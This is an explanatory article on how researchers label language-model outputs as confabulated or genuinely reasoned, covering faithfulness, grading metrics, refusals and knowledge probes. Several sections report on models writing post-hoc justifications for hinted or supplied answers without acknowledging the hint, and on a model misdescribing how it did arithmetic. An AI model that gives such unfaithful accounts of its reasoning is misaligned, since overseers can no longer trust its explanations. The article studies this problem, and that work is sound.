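# Constructing ground-truth labels for confabulated versus genuinely reasoned language model outputs

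## What does it mean to label an output confabulated or genuinely reasoned?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing one word or part of a word at a time. Before it answers, a model often writes out a series of steps, called a chain of thought or a trace. If the steps report what in fact produced the answer, the output is genuinely reasoned. An output is confabulated if it reads fluently and appears to show knowledge or reasoning, but the model's knowledge or actual process does not support it. Researchers want detectors, which are methods that score how likely an output is to be confabulated. To test a detector, they need outputs that someone has already labeled as confabulated or genuine. These labels are hard to obtain because nobody can simply look at the process behind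 an output.

One small puzzle is to find the fewest swaps that turn 111000 into a string of alternating ones and zeros. A solution might compare the string with 101010, find two differences, and count one swap. It might then compare the string with 010101, find four differences, count two swaps, and conclude that the answer is one. A model could write this exact solution twice, once when the prompt contains only the puzzle, and once when the prompt also ends with "The answer is 1" and the model writes its steps to fit. The two solutions would be equally correct and fluent because their text is identical.

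Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, built something very close to this pair. They trained versions of an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on 5,000 worked solutions to each of three kinds of puzzle, including the swapping one. One version saw only the question in its prompt, while another learned to write the same solutions with the correct answer also in the prompt. They chose puzzles on which a trace helps a lot. Qwen3-4B, a small model, solved 18% of the swapping puzzles without a trace and 100% with one. A model given the answer can skip the work of solving the puzzle, so they count the steps it writes as justification after the fact.

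Labelling an output confabulated because the prompt contained the answer seems reasonable, but it assumes that the model didn't work through the puzzle anyway, which it could still have done. Having the answer in the prompt makes the reasoning steps unnecessary, but doesn't show that they had no effect. The label "genuine" is even less certain. Liu and colleagues write that there is "no oracle" for healthy reasoning. They use the model's behaviour before any harmful training as their healthy standard, but admit that the original model may have had the same faults.

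Sometimes the text itself reveals a confabulation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) describes a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. The model's trace miscalculates the third side as 16 cm, then uses 13 in the sum without acknowledging the change. The 13 doesn't follow from the written steps, so it must have come from something outside them.

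In most cases, a trace's fit with the question and answer doesn't show whether it is confabulated, because many different traces can fit the same question and answer. *Recon* (2026), a paper on predicting what people will do, gives the example of someone who orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both fit the order, but one or both may have had nothing to do with it. The paper uses "reasoning" only for the process that led from the situation to the act, and "rationalization" for an explanation constructed with the act already known.

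Telling a model to keep the answer out of its reasoning can make the reasoning depend on the answer more. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write reasoning for answers they could see, and told some of them not to reveal the answer until the end. Fewer of the answer's words then appeared in the reasoning. The researchers also measured how uncertain the model was about each next word, with the answer visible and with it hidden, and averaged the difference over the trace. By this measure, the instruction increased the reasoning's dependence on the answer. Peng and colleagues think such traces are less coherent to a reader who sees only the question, so a careful reader may find some evidence of the problem. But their measurement requires the model's predictions under both conditions, which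 a finished text does not contain.

### Where the word comes from

The term "confabulation" comes from neurology, where it describes the false memories that some patients with brain damage or dementia produce and confidently believe. Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows long alcohol abuse, is a well-known cause. The patients' accounts are usually coherent and often draw on real events. Confabulation differs from lying because the patients don't intend to deceive anyone. A model that held the right answer but wrote a false one to mislead would be deceiving, and a label for confabulation should exclude that case.

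"Hallucination" is the more common term, and in writing about AI it has come to cover almost any false or misleading content that a model presents as fact. One can usually identify a hallucination in this sense by checking the output against the facts. Whether an output is confabulated also depends on how the model produced it, which fact-checking can't establish.

Psychologists and philosophers later extended the word to healthy people who give sincere but false reasons for what they do. The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer raised it.

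The same article describes an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling too far apart for one person to reach both. When people were stuck, Maier set one of the cords swinging as if by accident. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it within 45 seconds of this hint. Slightly less than a third later credited the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some participants had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

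Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would, rather than by introspection. In one of their supporting studies, students who read a passage from a novel said that a description of a baby's messy crib had added to the passage's emotional force, but a comparison with readers of a version without the description showed no effect. Readers who had not seen the description predicted almost exactly the effect that the others wrongly reported. On this account, even a correct report is correct only because the plausible cause happened to be the real one.

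In each of these studies the label "false report" comes from an experiment. The researchers varied a possible cause, compared groups, and only then looked at what people said. This method can show that a cause influenced a group, but not which members it influenced, and the same limit applies to language models. In a further study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The pairs raised the share of expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%, but the experiment could not identify the students who would have said "Tide" anyway. For some words, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the pairs had probably affected.

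Researchers still dispute how much the human evidence proves. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that participants may have been right to name some other cause as more important, or may have denied a silly-sounding influence out of embarrassment. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the article's legacy mixed because researchers cited it constantly but no experimental programme was carrying it on. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that the usual reading confuses the process of deciding with the causes of that process. On that view, a shopper might accurately report comparing the stockings but not know why the comparison came out as it did.

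The comparison with people is also inexact because the shoppers explained their choices after making them, whereas a model writes its trace before its answer. The model then generates the answer from text that includes the whole trace, so the steps in the trace can be a cause of the answer, unlike an explanation given afterward.

### Three uses of one label

Researchers use "confabulated" and its near-synonyms for at least three things, and each requires different evidence. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contains examples of all three. Anthropic's researchers traced some of the internal computations behind particular answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

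"Confabulated" can describe a false answer that a model gives when it lacks the relevant information. In one study, a model declined by default to answer questions about people. For a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, internal signals that mark a known answer turned off this refusal. When the researchers activated those signals for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. Similar errors can occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Labelling an answer confabulated in this sense requires evidence about what information the model had. Some researchers apply the term only to wrong answers that also vary arbitrarily when the same question is repeated.

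The "confabulated" label also covers a false account of how the model reached its answer. When asked for 36 + 59, the model correctly answered 95. One part of its computation estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined the last digit. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately. This closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's view of how people explain their own behaviour. Since the model could do the sum, a labeller needs evidence of the method it used to judge whether its explanation was true.

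Finally, a model may build its reasoning to fit an answer it has already settled on. When asked to calculate the cosine of a large number and given a hint about the result, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) call it motivated reasoning when a model moves to a hinted answer and writes a trace that justifies the answer without acknowledging the hint. A model may also settle on its answer early without a hint. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, and report that models trained to follow instructions have often determined their answer before they write the first step. In such cases, the labeller needs to know when the model settled on its answer and whether the steps could still have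 changed it. An early answer suggests that the reasoning was built to fit it, but is not proof, because a person can also see a result at a glance and then honestly check it.

The three uses overlap, but they can give the same output different labels. If a model adds 36 and 59 correctly but misdescribes how it did so, its output is confabulated when the question is whether it described its method correctly, and sound when the question is whether it knew the answer. A detector that finds invented biographies may therefore not help find invented methods. Even direct tracing leaves room for doubt about individual cases, since Anthropic says its technique captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts.

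### Right answers and genuine processes

An answer can be right or wrong whether or not the steps report the process that produced it. The triangle problem can illustrate all four combinations.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuinely reasoned** | The model calculates a third side of 13 cm, adds the three sides and gets 30 cm. | The model miscalculates the third side as 16 cm, adds the three sides and gets 33 cm. |
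| **Confabulated** | The prompt contains the answer, 30 cm. The model takes it from there and writes a derivation to match. | The prompt contains a false sum, 32 cm. The model copies it and presents it as its own addition. |

A labeller who marks every wrong answer as confabulated and every right one as genuine will mislabel both the 33 cm and the 30 cm answers. The 33 cm answer is wrong but genuinely reasoned, since its steps show where the number came from and let a reader find and correct the error. The derivation of 30 cm contains no error, but it is confabulated because it was built from the supplied answer.

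*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) gives some experimental support for separating the two questions. In the study, language models made choices on two technical tasks and explained them. When the models chose settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, their choices succeeded more often than their explanations were correct, by 31 percentage points. When they tuned the settings that govern how a machine-learning system trains, the explanations did better than the choices, by 30 points. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks. The gap shifted by 61 points between the tasks, with a wide margin of error (33 to 91), and Chacón Sartori does not claim that the result extends beyond these two tasks. The study checked explanations against what the compiler or the training run did, so it shows that success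 and correct explanation can occur without each other, but not whether an explanation described the model's own process.

### Faithful and plausible

The standard term for that last property is faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be either one without the other. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on a program's stated reasons when deciding how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

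Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people who assign labels should not use human judgement of an explanation's quality to measure faithfulness. Readers can report whether an explanation convinces them, but not whether it matches how the model worked, because if they already knew that, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to scoring explanations against correct answers supplied by people, since an explanation can be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong.

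Showing that an explanation is useful also doesn't establish that it reflects how a program works. They imagine a program that highlights random content words in a text when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the program works.

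Barez and colleagues use "faithful" differently, requiring a trace to be procedurally correct as well as true to the model's process. By their definition, the trace that ends in 33 cm is unfaithful because its arithmetic is wrong, although it is faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition is better for labelling confabulation because it separates mistakes from invented reasons, and "faithful" has their meaning from here on.

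Any explanation leaves out some of what happened inside the model, so a critic can almost always find some way in which it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore recommend grading faithfulness by degree instead of using a yes-or-no label. Most tests of detectors still need two groups of outputs, so someone has to choose a cutoff.

### Scores for detectors, scores for labellers

Detectors are usually scored against these labels by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen confabulated output a higher score than a randomly chosen genuinely reasoned one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every confabulated output scores above every genuine one.

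Suppose that a detector scores two outputs labelled confabulated at 0.9 and 0.5, and three labelled genuine at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The confabulated output has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one confabulated and one genuine output, the exception being 0.5 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Now suppose that the output with the score of 0.7 was mislabelled and was really confabulated. Correcting its label raises the AUROC to 1 without any change to the detector, because every confabulated output now has a higher score than every genuine one.

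Cohen's kappa measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Suppose two people label 100 traces and each marks 10 as confabulated, but only 5 traces are marked by both. They agree on 5 confabulated traces and 85 genuine ones, which is 90% of the total. If each had picked 10 traces at random, they would still have agreed on about 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The correction matters most when one label is rare.

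Neither number shows that the labels mean what they are supposed to mean. A label can be wrong because someone misapplied the definition, which is label noise, or because the definition picks out the wrong thing. Researchers call a cue like the false sum of 32 cm a hint when they add it to a prompt to measure its effect. They commonly label a trace unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the trace does not mention the hint. A tired reader may overlook a mention of the hint, but a second reader will probably catch the mistake.

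The criterion itself may also be flawed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's computation is spread over many parallel operations, so any verbal account of it has to compress and select. A trace that leaves out the hint might therefore be incomplete without misrepresenting the rest of the computation. If that is right, two careful readers could apply the criterion correctly, reach a kappa of 1, and still label some merely incomplete traces as unfaithful. Adding readers would not correct these labels, because they would apply the same criterion.

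## Can questions with known answers show that an output was confabulated?

The most common way to find confabulated outputs is to ask a model questions with known answers. Researchers grade each output against a reference answer and label the wrong ones confabulated or, in most of this literature, "hallucinated". A program or a judge model (a language model that reads outputs and assigns labels) can do the grading, so the method yields thousands of labels with little manual work.

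Checking an output against a known answer can show at most that the output is false, not that it was confabulated. Even that requires a correct reference answer, a grader that recognises correct answers in unfamiliar wording, and a sensible way to treat refusals. Researchers have found problems with all three, some large enough to change which detector looks best.

### The questions

TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and NQ-Open, which draws on real Google searches, are still commonly used. According to *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), modern models do so well on such sets that the scores are no longer very informative about the best ones. The paper instead works with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, mostly about obscure facts, that OpenAI released in late 2024. One example is how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride, a college team, in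 the 2017-18 season (the answer is 25).

Other questions concern events after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. A model can't have read about such events, so it should decline to answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) combined such questions with questions about older facts, both well known and obscure, in a set called ConfabQA. Some researchers ask questions that nobody could answer from the evidence given. For *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) made videos that hide the outcome of a physical event and asked models what happened.

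### Wrong reference answers

If a reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the true answer gets the label "confabulated". An early version of ConfabQA included a question about the half-life of the muon, a short-lived particle, with 2.197 microseconds as the reference answer. That is the muon's mean lifetime, and its half-life is about 1.52 microseconds. Kazei had written the answer from memory, and an outside check caught the error, which no later step in the procedure could have exposed.

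Widely used question sets have the same problem. Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. Many of the cuts removed repetition (119 of the original questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities) or balanced the topics. But they also compared the sources for the 1,218 questions left at that stage and dropped 145, about 12%, mostly because a question was ambiguous or its sources disagreed. They corrected other references where they could.

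They also replaced single numerical answers with acceptable ranges, so any longitude for Lilongwe between 33.7586 and 33.8022 degrees now counts as correct. Some answers that had been marked wrong became right, which raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tested, from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

Haas and colleagues favoured questions that leading models got wrong, to leave room for future models to improve. This selection may increase the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because every well-informed model will fail those questions. The obvious remedy is to check the reference answers after filtering, as Haas and colleagues mostly did.

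Correcting one question set does not correct the sets built from it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found old mistakes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, unchanged in later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants. ConfabQA also still has mistakes. An automated check of its 400 unverified questions using web search flagged 22 for a wrong reference or a false premise and another 43 as ambiguous, though nobody has verified these findings.

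### Grading by matching words

Even with a correct reference answer, the grader still has to decide whether an output matches it. The simplest graders search the output for the reference. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026), which introduces a new detector, labels an output factual if it contains the reference as a string and a hallucination if it doesn't. This rule would accept "Somalia" when the reference is "Mali", and it would reject a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference.

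Many tests of detectors use ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the output and the reference answer, even if other words come between them. It divides the length of that sequence separately by the number of words in the output and the number in the reference, then takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. A common rule labels any output that scores below 0.3 as hallucinated.

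Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". The shared sequence is one word long, so the fractions are 1/6 and 1, and the score is 2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1), or about 0.29. The grader labels this correct answer hallucinated. Now suppose the model is asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, and it answers "Rod Taylor" instead of "Rod Steiger". Both fractions are 1/2, so the score is 0.5, and the grader labels this wrong answer correct.

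In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE's labels with human judgments. Three annotators judged each of 200 answers that a Mistral 7B model had given to NQ-Open questions. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.80. ROUGE had a recall of 0.957, so it flagged nearly all the answers the annotators considered wrong. But its precision was 0.401, so the annotators considered about 60% of the answers it flagged right. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, had the same recall and a precision of 0.736.

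These figures overstate ROUGE's usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge model disagreed. Across the full question sets, ROUGE's precision averaged 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B, measured against the judge's labels. ROUGE therefore still labeled many correct answers as "hallucinated".

The choice of grader changed how good the detectors looked. One simple detector uses perplexity, which is high when a model gave low probability to the words it wrote. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, its AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE labels but 0.584 with the judge's labels, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Janiak and colleagues report this as a fall of 45.9%, the largest they found, but they divided by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the fall is 31%.

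Other detectors' scores fell less, and a few rose. Perplexity itself rose from 0.733 to 0.789 on Llama's TriviaQA answers. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers to one question and measures how much their meanings vary, was among the steadiest detectors. Its average rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama and fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral.

A grader that compares meaning rather than exact wording can still apply the wrong test. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes an answer that the reference fully supports from one that is true. In its comparison with human labels on 900 question-answer pairs, graders that came close to requiring full support erred mostly by flagging correct answers as hallucinated. For example, a model asked who governed Assam in early 1949 might correctly name Sri Prakasa and add the dates of his term. The reference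 contains only the name, so a strict grader would treat the dates as hallucinated. Haas and colleagues found that SimpleQA's original automatic grader also had trouble with this kind of extra information.

### When the detector shares the grader's bias

Grading mistakes would do less harm if they were random. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that mistakes unrelated to a detector's scores pull its AUROC toward 0.5 but should leave the ranking of detectors intact, provided the grader is better than chance. Some detectors gain an unfair advantage if something affects both the mistakes and the scores, as response length does in the paper's main example.

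Some detectors use the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each successive word or part of a word. Every factor is below 1, so the product shrinks as the answer grows, and these detectors are more likely to flag long answers. ROUGE also gives long answers lower scores, as it did with the sentence about Paris. When a long answer is correct but ROUGE labels it wrong, a detector that flags it is credited with a correct detection.

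One mislabeled answer can make a useless detector look perfect. Suppose a detector only counts words and treats longer answers as more likely to be wrong. If two correct answers have 4 and 20 words and two wrong ones have 5 and 19, the detector ranks the wrong answer higher in two of the four possible pairs, so its AUROC is 0.5. If the grader mislabels the 20-word answer as wrong, all three answers labeled wrong are longer than the one still labeled correct, and the AUROC rises to 1.

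Janiak and colleagues produced a similar effect by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers. The repetition added no information, but on NQ-Open the AUROC measured with ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repeats.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight detectors under seven kinds of grader, using four question sets and four models. They also collected four human labels for each of 450 answers. ROUGE-L's kappa with the annotators fell from about 0.46 at a cutoff of 0.1 to about 0.2 at the common cutoff of 0.3 and zero at 0.5. A judge model's kappa with the annotators was 0.80 to 0.85, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 between annotators.

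This is good evidence for preferring judge models to word matching. But the annotators were told to compare each answer with its reference and ignore their own knowledge. Their agreement with the judge therefore doesn't show that the answers they accepted were true, because a wrong reference would have misled both the annotators and the judge.

The two studies differ on whether answer length remains useful under better grading. Using labels from a judge model, Janiak and colleagues found that the average length of several answers to the same question had a mean AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral's outputs. Of the five more complex detectors compared, only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732. On Llama's outputs, length scored 0.721, behind perplexity at 0.784. Santilli and colleagues found that length did well under word-matching graders but came last under judge models.

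The prompts may explain some of the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves little room for length to vary. In one experiment by Janiak and colleagues, wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as right ones even when the prompt asked for concise answers, and asking for much longer answers reduced accuracy from about 70% to 60%. Length may therefore help predict errors in some settings. Because length is so easy to measure, a detector is of little use unless it predicts errors better than length does.

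### Refusals

A refusal to answer is not a confabulation, because the model has not presented anything as knowledge. Graders with only two labels usually count refusals as errors. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* does this, and so do Janiak and colleagues, although their judge model can distinguish refusals from errors.

Pooling wrong answers with non-answers gives detectors an easy way to score well. *Grad Detect* (2026) labelled responses to TriviaQA questions as correct, incorrect or not answered. Its detector distinguished answers from non-answers with 94–99% accuracy, depending on the model, but right answers from wrong ones with only 73–78%.

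Kazei also graded ConfabQA in three ways. The main subject was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and its 784 outputs came out as follows.

| Questions | Correct | Refusal | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 89 | 0 | 54 | 143 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 0 | 102 | 153 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 | 488 |
| All | 235 | 147 | 402 | 784 |

With two labels, the 147 refusals would make up 27% of the "hallucinated" outputs. A detector that recognised every refusal and guessed about everything else would have an AUROC of 0.63 (0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 0.5), even though it could not tell false answers from correct ones. Llama 3.2 3B refused far more often, in 475 of the 487 cases where it failed to answer a post-cutoff question correctly. The same detector would have an AUROC of about 0.94 on Llama's outputs.

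With three labels, graders must also distinguish refusals from wrong answers. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with web search, then regraded all 784. The two agreed on 87% of them, a kappa of 0.78. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with Qwen's grades on all 30 answers in a sample. No person took part, so the kappa measures agreement between two models.

The second grader was stricter, marking 45 of Qwen's 235 "correct" answers and 38 of its 147 "refusals" as wrong. Some of the refusals do look like false claims. When asked who was Treasury Secretary in January 2025, the model replied that there was none as of that date. This counted as a refusal, although its denial that Ridley Scott had directed a sequel to *Gladiator* counted as wrong.

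### Is the detector reading the model or the question?

If a question set contains only famous old facts and recent events, the model will get most of the old ones right and most of the recent ones wrong. A classifier could then appear to detect confabulation by checking whether the question contains "2025", without examining the model. ConfabQA includes obscure questions to prevent this. Their answers were probably in the training data, yet Qwen3-1.7B got two-thirds of them wrong, so wrong answers are no longer limited almost entirely to recent events.

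Kazei trained probes on the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model began to answer, and compared them with four baselines that had no access to the model. The baselines used the question's words, simple features such as its length and any year it mentioned, its subject area, and its expected difficulty. If a baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model carries a signal about its own answer. The figures below are accuracies for Qwen3-1.7B.

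| What the classifier predicts | Best baseline | Probe | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| The same, post-cutoff questions only | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |
| Correct or not, all questions | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, pre-cutoff questions | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure questions | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |

The probe clearly beat the baselines at telling refusals from wrong answers. At predicting correctness, it reached 82% accuracy, while a classifier with no access to the model reached 80%. The differences from the baselines on correctness were no larger than the variation between test splits (3 to 6 points), so on these questions the probe added little or nothing to what could be predicted from the question alone.

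Even the successful probe may not have detected confabulation itself. Qwen's refusals nearly all begin with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei translated the probe's direction back into words, the ten strongest were all forms of "as". The probe seems to detect how the model is about to begin its reply. If the judge model also relied on those opening words to label refusals, the probe and the judge would share a bias, as they can with length. Gemini's stricter labels give this suspicion some support, because with them the probe's margin over a baseline that used only the question's words fell from 7.7 points to 3.9. The margin for correctness rose from 6.0 to 9.8, so changing the judge can raise or lower the margin.

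The results also depend on the model. On ConfabQA, the probe's margin in telling refusals from wrong answers was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the variation between splits. Llama's probe did much better on samples from TriviaQA and from PopQA, another set of factual questions, where it predicted correctness 21.3 and 24.9 points better than the question-only baselines, compared with 9.6 and 4.4 for Qwen's. Most of that margin remained when Kazei left out the refusals (17.7 and 20.8 points), so Llama does seem to have an internal signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. Kazei suggests this is because Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions it had confidently got wrong, a step that the published accounts of the other two models don't describe. The models differ in many other ways, so this remains a guess.

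### Lucky guesses and questions without answers

Grading against reference answers also makes the opposite error, labeling a lucky guess genuine even though the model's knowledge does not support it. On a set of two-choice questions, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will get about 80% right, and a quarter of its correct answers will be lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are less likely on open-ended questions, but still possible.

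Qwen3-1.7B answered 95 of the 488 post-cutoff questions correctly. Those answers would have to be guesses or inferences if the model could not have read about the events, but it may have read about some of them. By ConfabQA's own dates, 107 of the 488 answers were already true before the stated cutoff, and Kazei suspects that later stages of training taught the model a few recent facts about companies such as OpenAI and SpaceX. Grading marks a learned fact and a lucky guess as equally correct, so it can't show how many of the 95 were lucky guesses.

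Unanswerable questions avoid this problem because no definite answer is justified. In TRAPSBench, Pramono and colleagues used a physics simulator to generate 1,404 matched pairs, each with one answerable and one unanswerable item. In the unanswerable item, a wall blocks the view, the video stops before a chaotic motion such as a tumbling die has settled, or the question is faulty, for instance because it mentions a ball that isn't there. They call any failure to abstain on these items a confabulation. The answerable items make it possible to detect models that refuse everything.

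Their score multiplies a model's accuracy on answerable questions by the difference between its abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable ones, with a minimum of zero. A model that always or never abstains therefore scores zero. Under an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of sixteen models, with an average of 0.292. It answered 63% of the answerable questions correctly, and abstained on 49% of the unanswerable ones and 1.5% of the answerable ones.

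These labels depend on the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a reduced reasoning budget, abstained on 30% of the unanswerable questions under the ordinary prompt and on 86% when told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. Some failures to abstain may therefore occur because a model treats an ordinary question as a request for its best guess, which is not obviously a confabulation. But Pramono and colleagues found evidence against this explanation when they classified about 100 such failures from each of six models: 87–99% of them described things that the video did not show.

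## How can researchers tell whether the model knew the answer?

When researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for the national animal of Greenland, it answered "Polar bear", the reference answer in TriviaQA. When they put an instruction to be truthful and accurate before the same question, it answered "Arctic fox". Another model might say "Arctic fox" because it never learned the right answer. Grading against a reference gives both wrong answers the same label, even though only the second model didn't know the right one.

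An answer that comes from ignorance is clearly confabulation, but Llama's "Arctic fox" is harder to classify. Llama was able to produce the right answer, so the error may be closer to a slip. A better prompt might be enough to fix it, whereas a model that lacks the answer has to look it up or decline to answer.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, call errors from ignorance HK− and errors despite knowledge HK+ (H is for hallucination and K for knowledge). Each label applies to a question for a particular model, since models know different things. In each pair of the study's three models, both models knew about 80% of the TriviaQA questions that either knew, and about 60% for Natural Questions. Of the HK+ errors that either made on questions both knew, only 10–36% were shared. HK+ labels made for one model are therefore mostly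 wrong for another.

### Establishing what a model knows

The procedure in the study is called WACK, for "wrong answers despite having correct knowledge". It has four steps.

1. The model sees three solved examples and then answers each question six times. One answer uses the most probable continuation at every step. The other five are random samples at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that favours likely words more than the model's own probabilities do.
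2. If none of the six answers contains the reference answer, the question gets the label HK−.
3. If all six contain it, the question counts as known. Questions with one to five right answers drop out.
4. The model answers each known question once more, with an altered prompt. A right answer gets the label "factually correct" and a wrong one gets HK+.

The researchers tried four kinds of altered prompt. The "truthful" prompts ask for accuracy, and the "persona" prompts ask for help in the voice of a character. The "Alice-Bob" prompt contains typing errors and a story about a weak student who only needs to pass a test. The "snowballing" prompts begin with three wrongly answered questions, such as one that gives Berlin as the capital of France. Llama's results on TriviaQA were as follows.

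| Altered prompt | Factually correct | Wrong despite knowledge (HK+) | Wrong for lack of knowledge (HK−) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 14,987 | 842 | 7,356 |
| Persona | 15,062 | 767 | 7,356 |
| Alice-Bob | 14,851 | 978 | 7,356 |
| Snowballing | 14,154 | 1,675 | 7,356 |

With the truthful prompts, the model got 5.3% of the known questions wrong, and these errors made up about a tenth of all false answers. The HK− count is the same in every row because the researchers assign that label before altering the prompt.

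The HK+ count is twice as high with the snowballing prompts as with the truthful ones, so a question labelled "factually correct" might have become HK+ with different wording. The truthful prompts also came with one solved example instead of three, so the instruction to be accurate may not have caused all of the 842 errors. An HK+ label shows that the model answered correctly in one setting and incorrectly in another, but not which difference between the settings caused the error.

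### How many samples are enough?

A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of getting five samples in a row wrong. If its most probable answer is also wrong, WACK will label the question HK−, even though the model sometimes answers it correctly. The opposite error is just as likely for a model that answers correctly 70% of the time, since it has the same 17% chance of getting all five samples right.

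With ten samples, the chance of missing an answer the model gives 30% of the time would drop to about 3%. But a perfect score would be harder to get, so more questions would end up in the middle group and be excluded.

Temperature also affects how often the right answer appears. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the possible next words and rescales them to add up to 1. If the right answer is a single word with a probability of 0.3 and its only rival has 0.7, the right answer's share falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. The chance that five samples all miss it rises from about 17% to 43%.

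For Llama on TriviaQA, the middle group contained only 816 of 24,001 questions. This small share is reassuring, although the low temperature probably pushed some questions out of the middle. But the group is almost as large as the HK+ set, which has 842 questions, so a different rule for the middle group could change the HK+ set considerably. Simhi and colleagues repeated the classification on 1,000 questions with other temperatures, numbers of samples, answer lengths and solved examples. On average, any two of the eight versions agreed on 92–94% of the questions. Agreement was lowest, at about 80%, when the prompt had no solved examples. The labels are therefore fairly stable, but all eight versions could mislabel the same questions.

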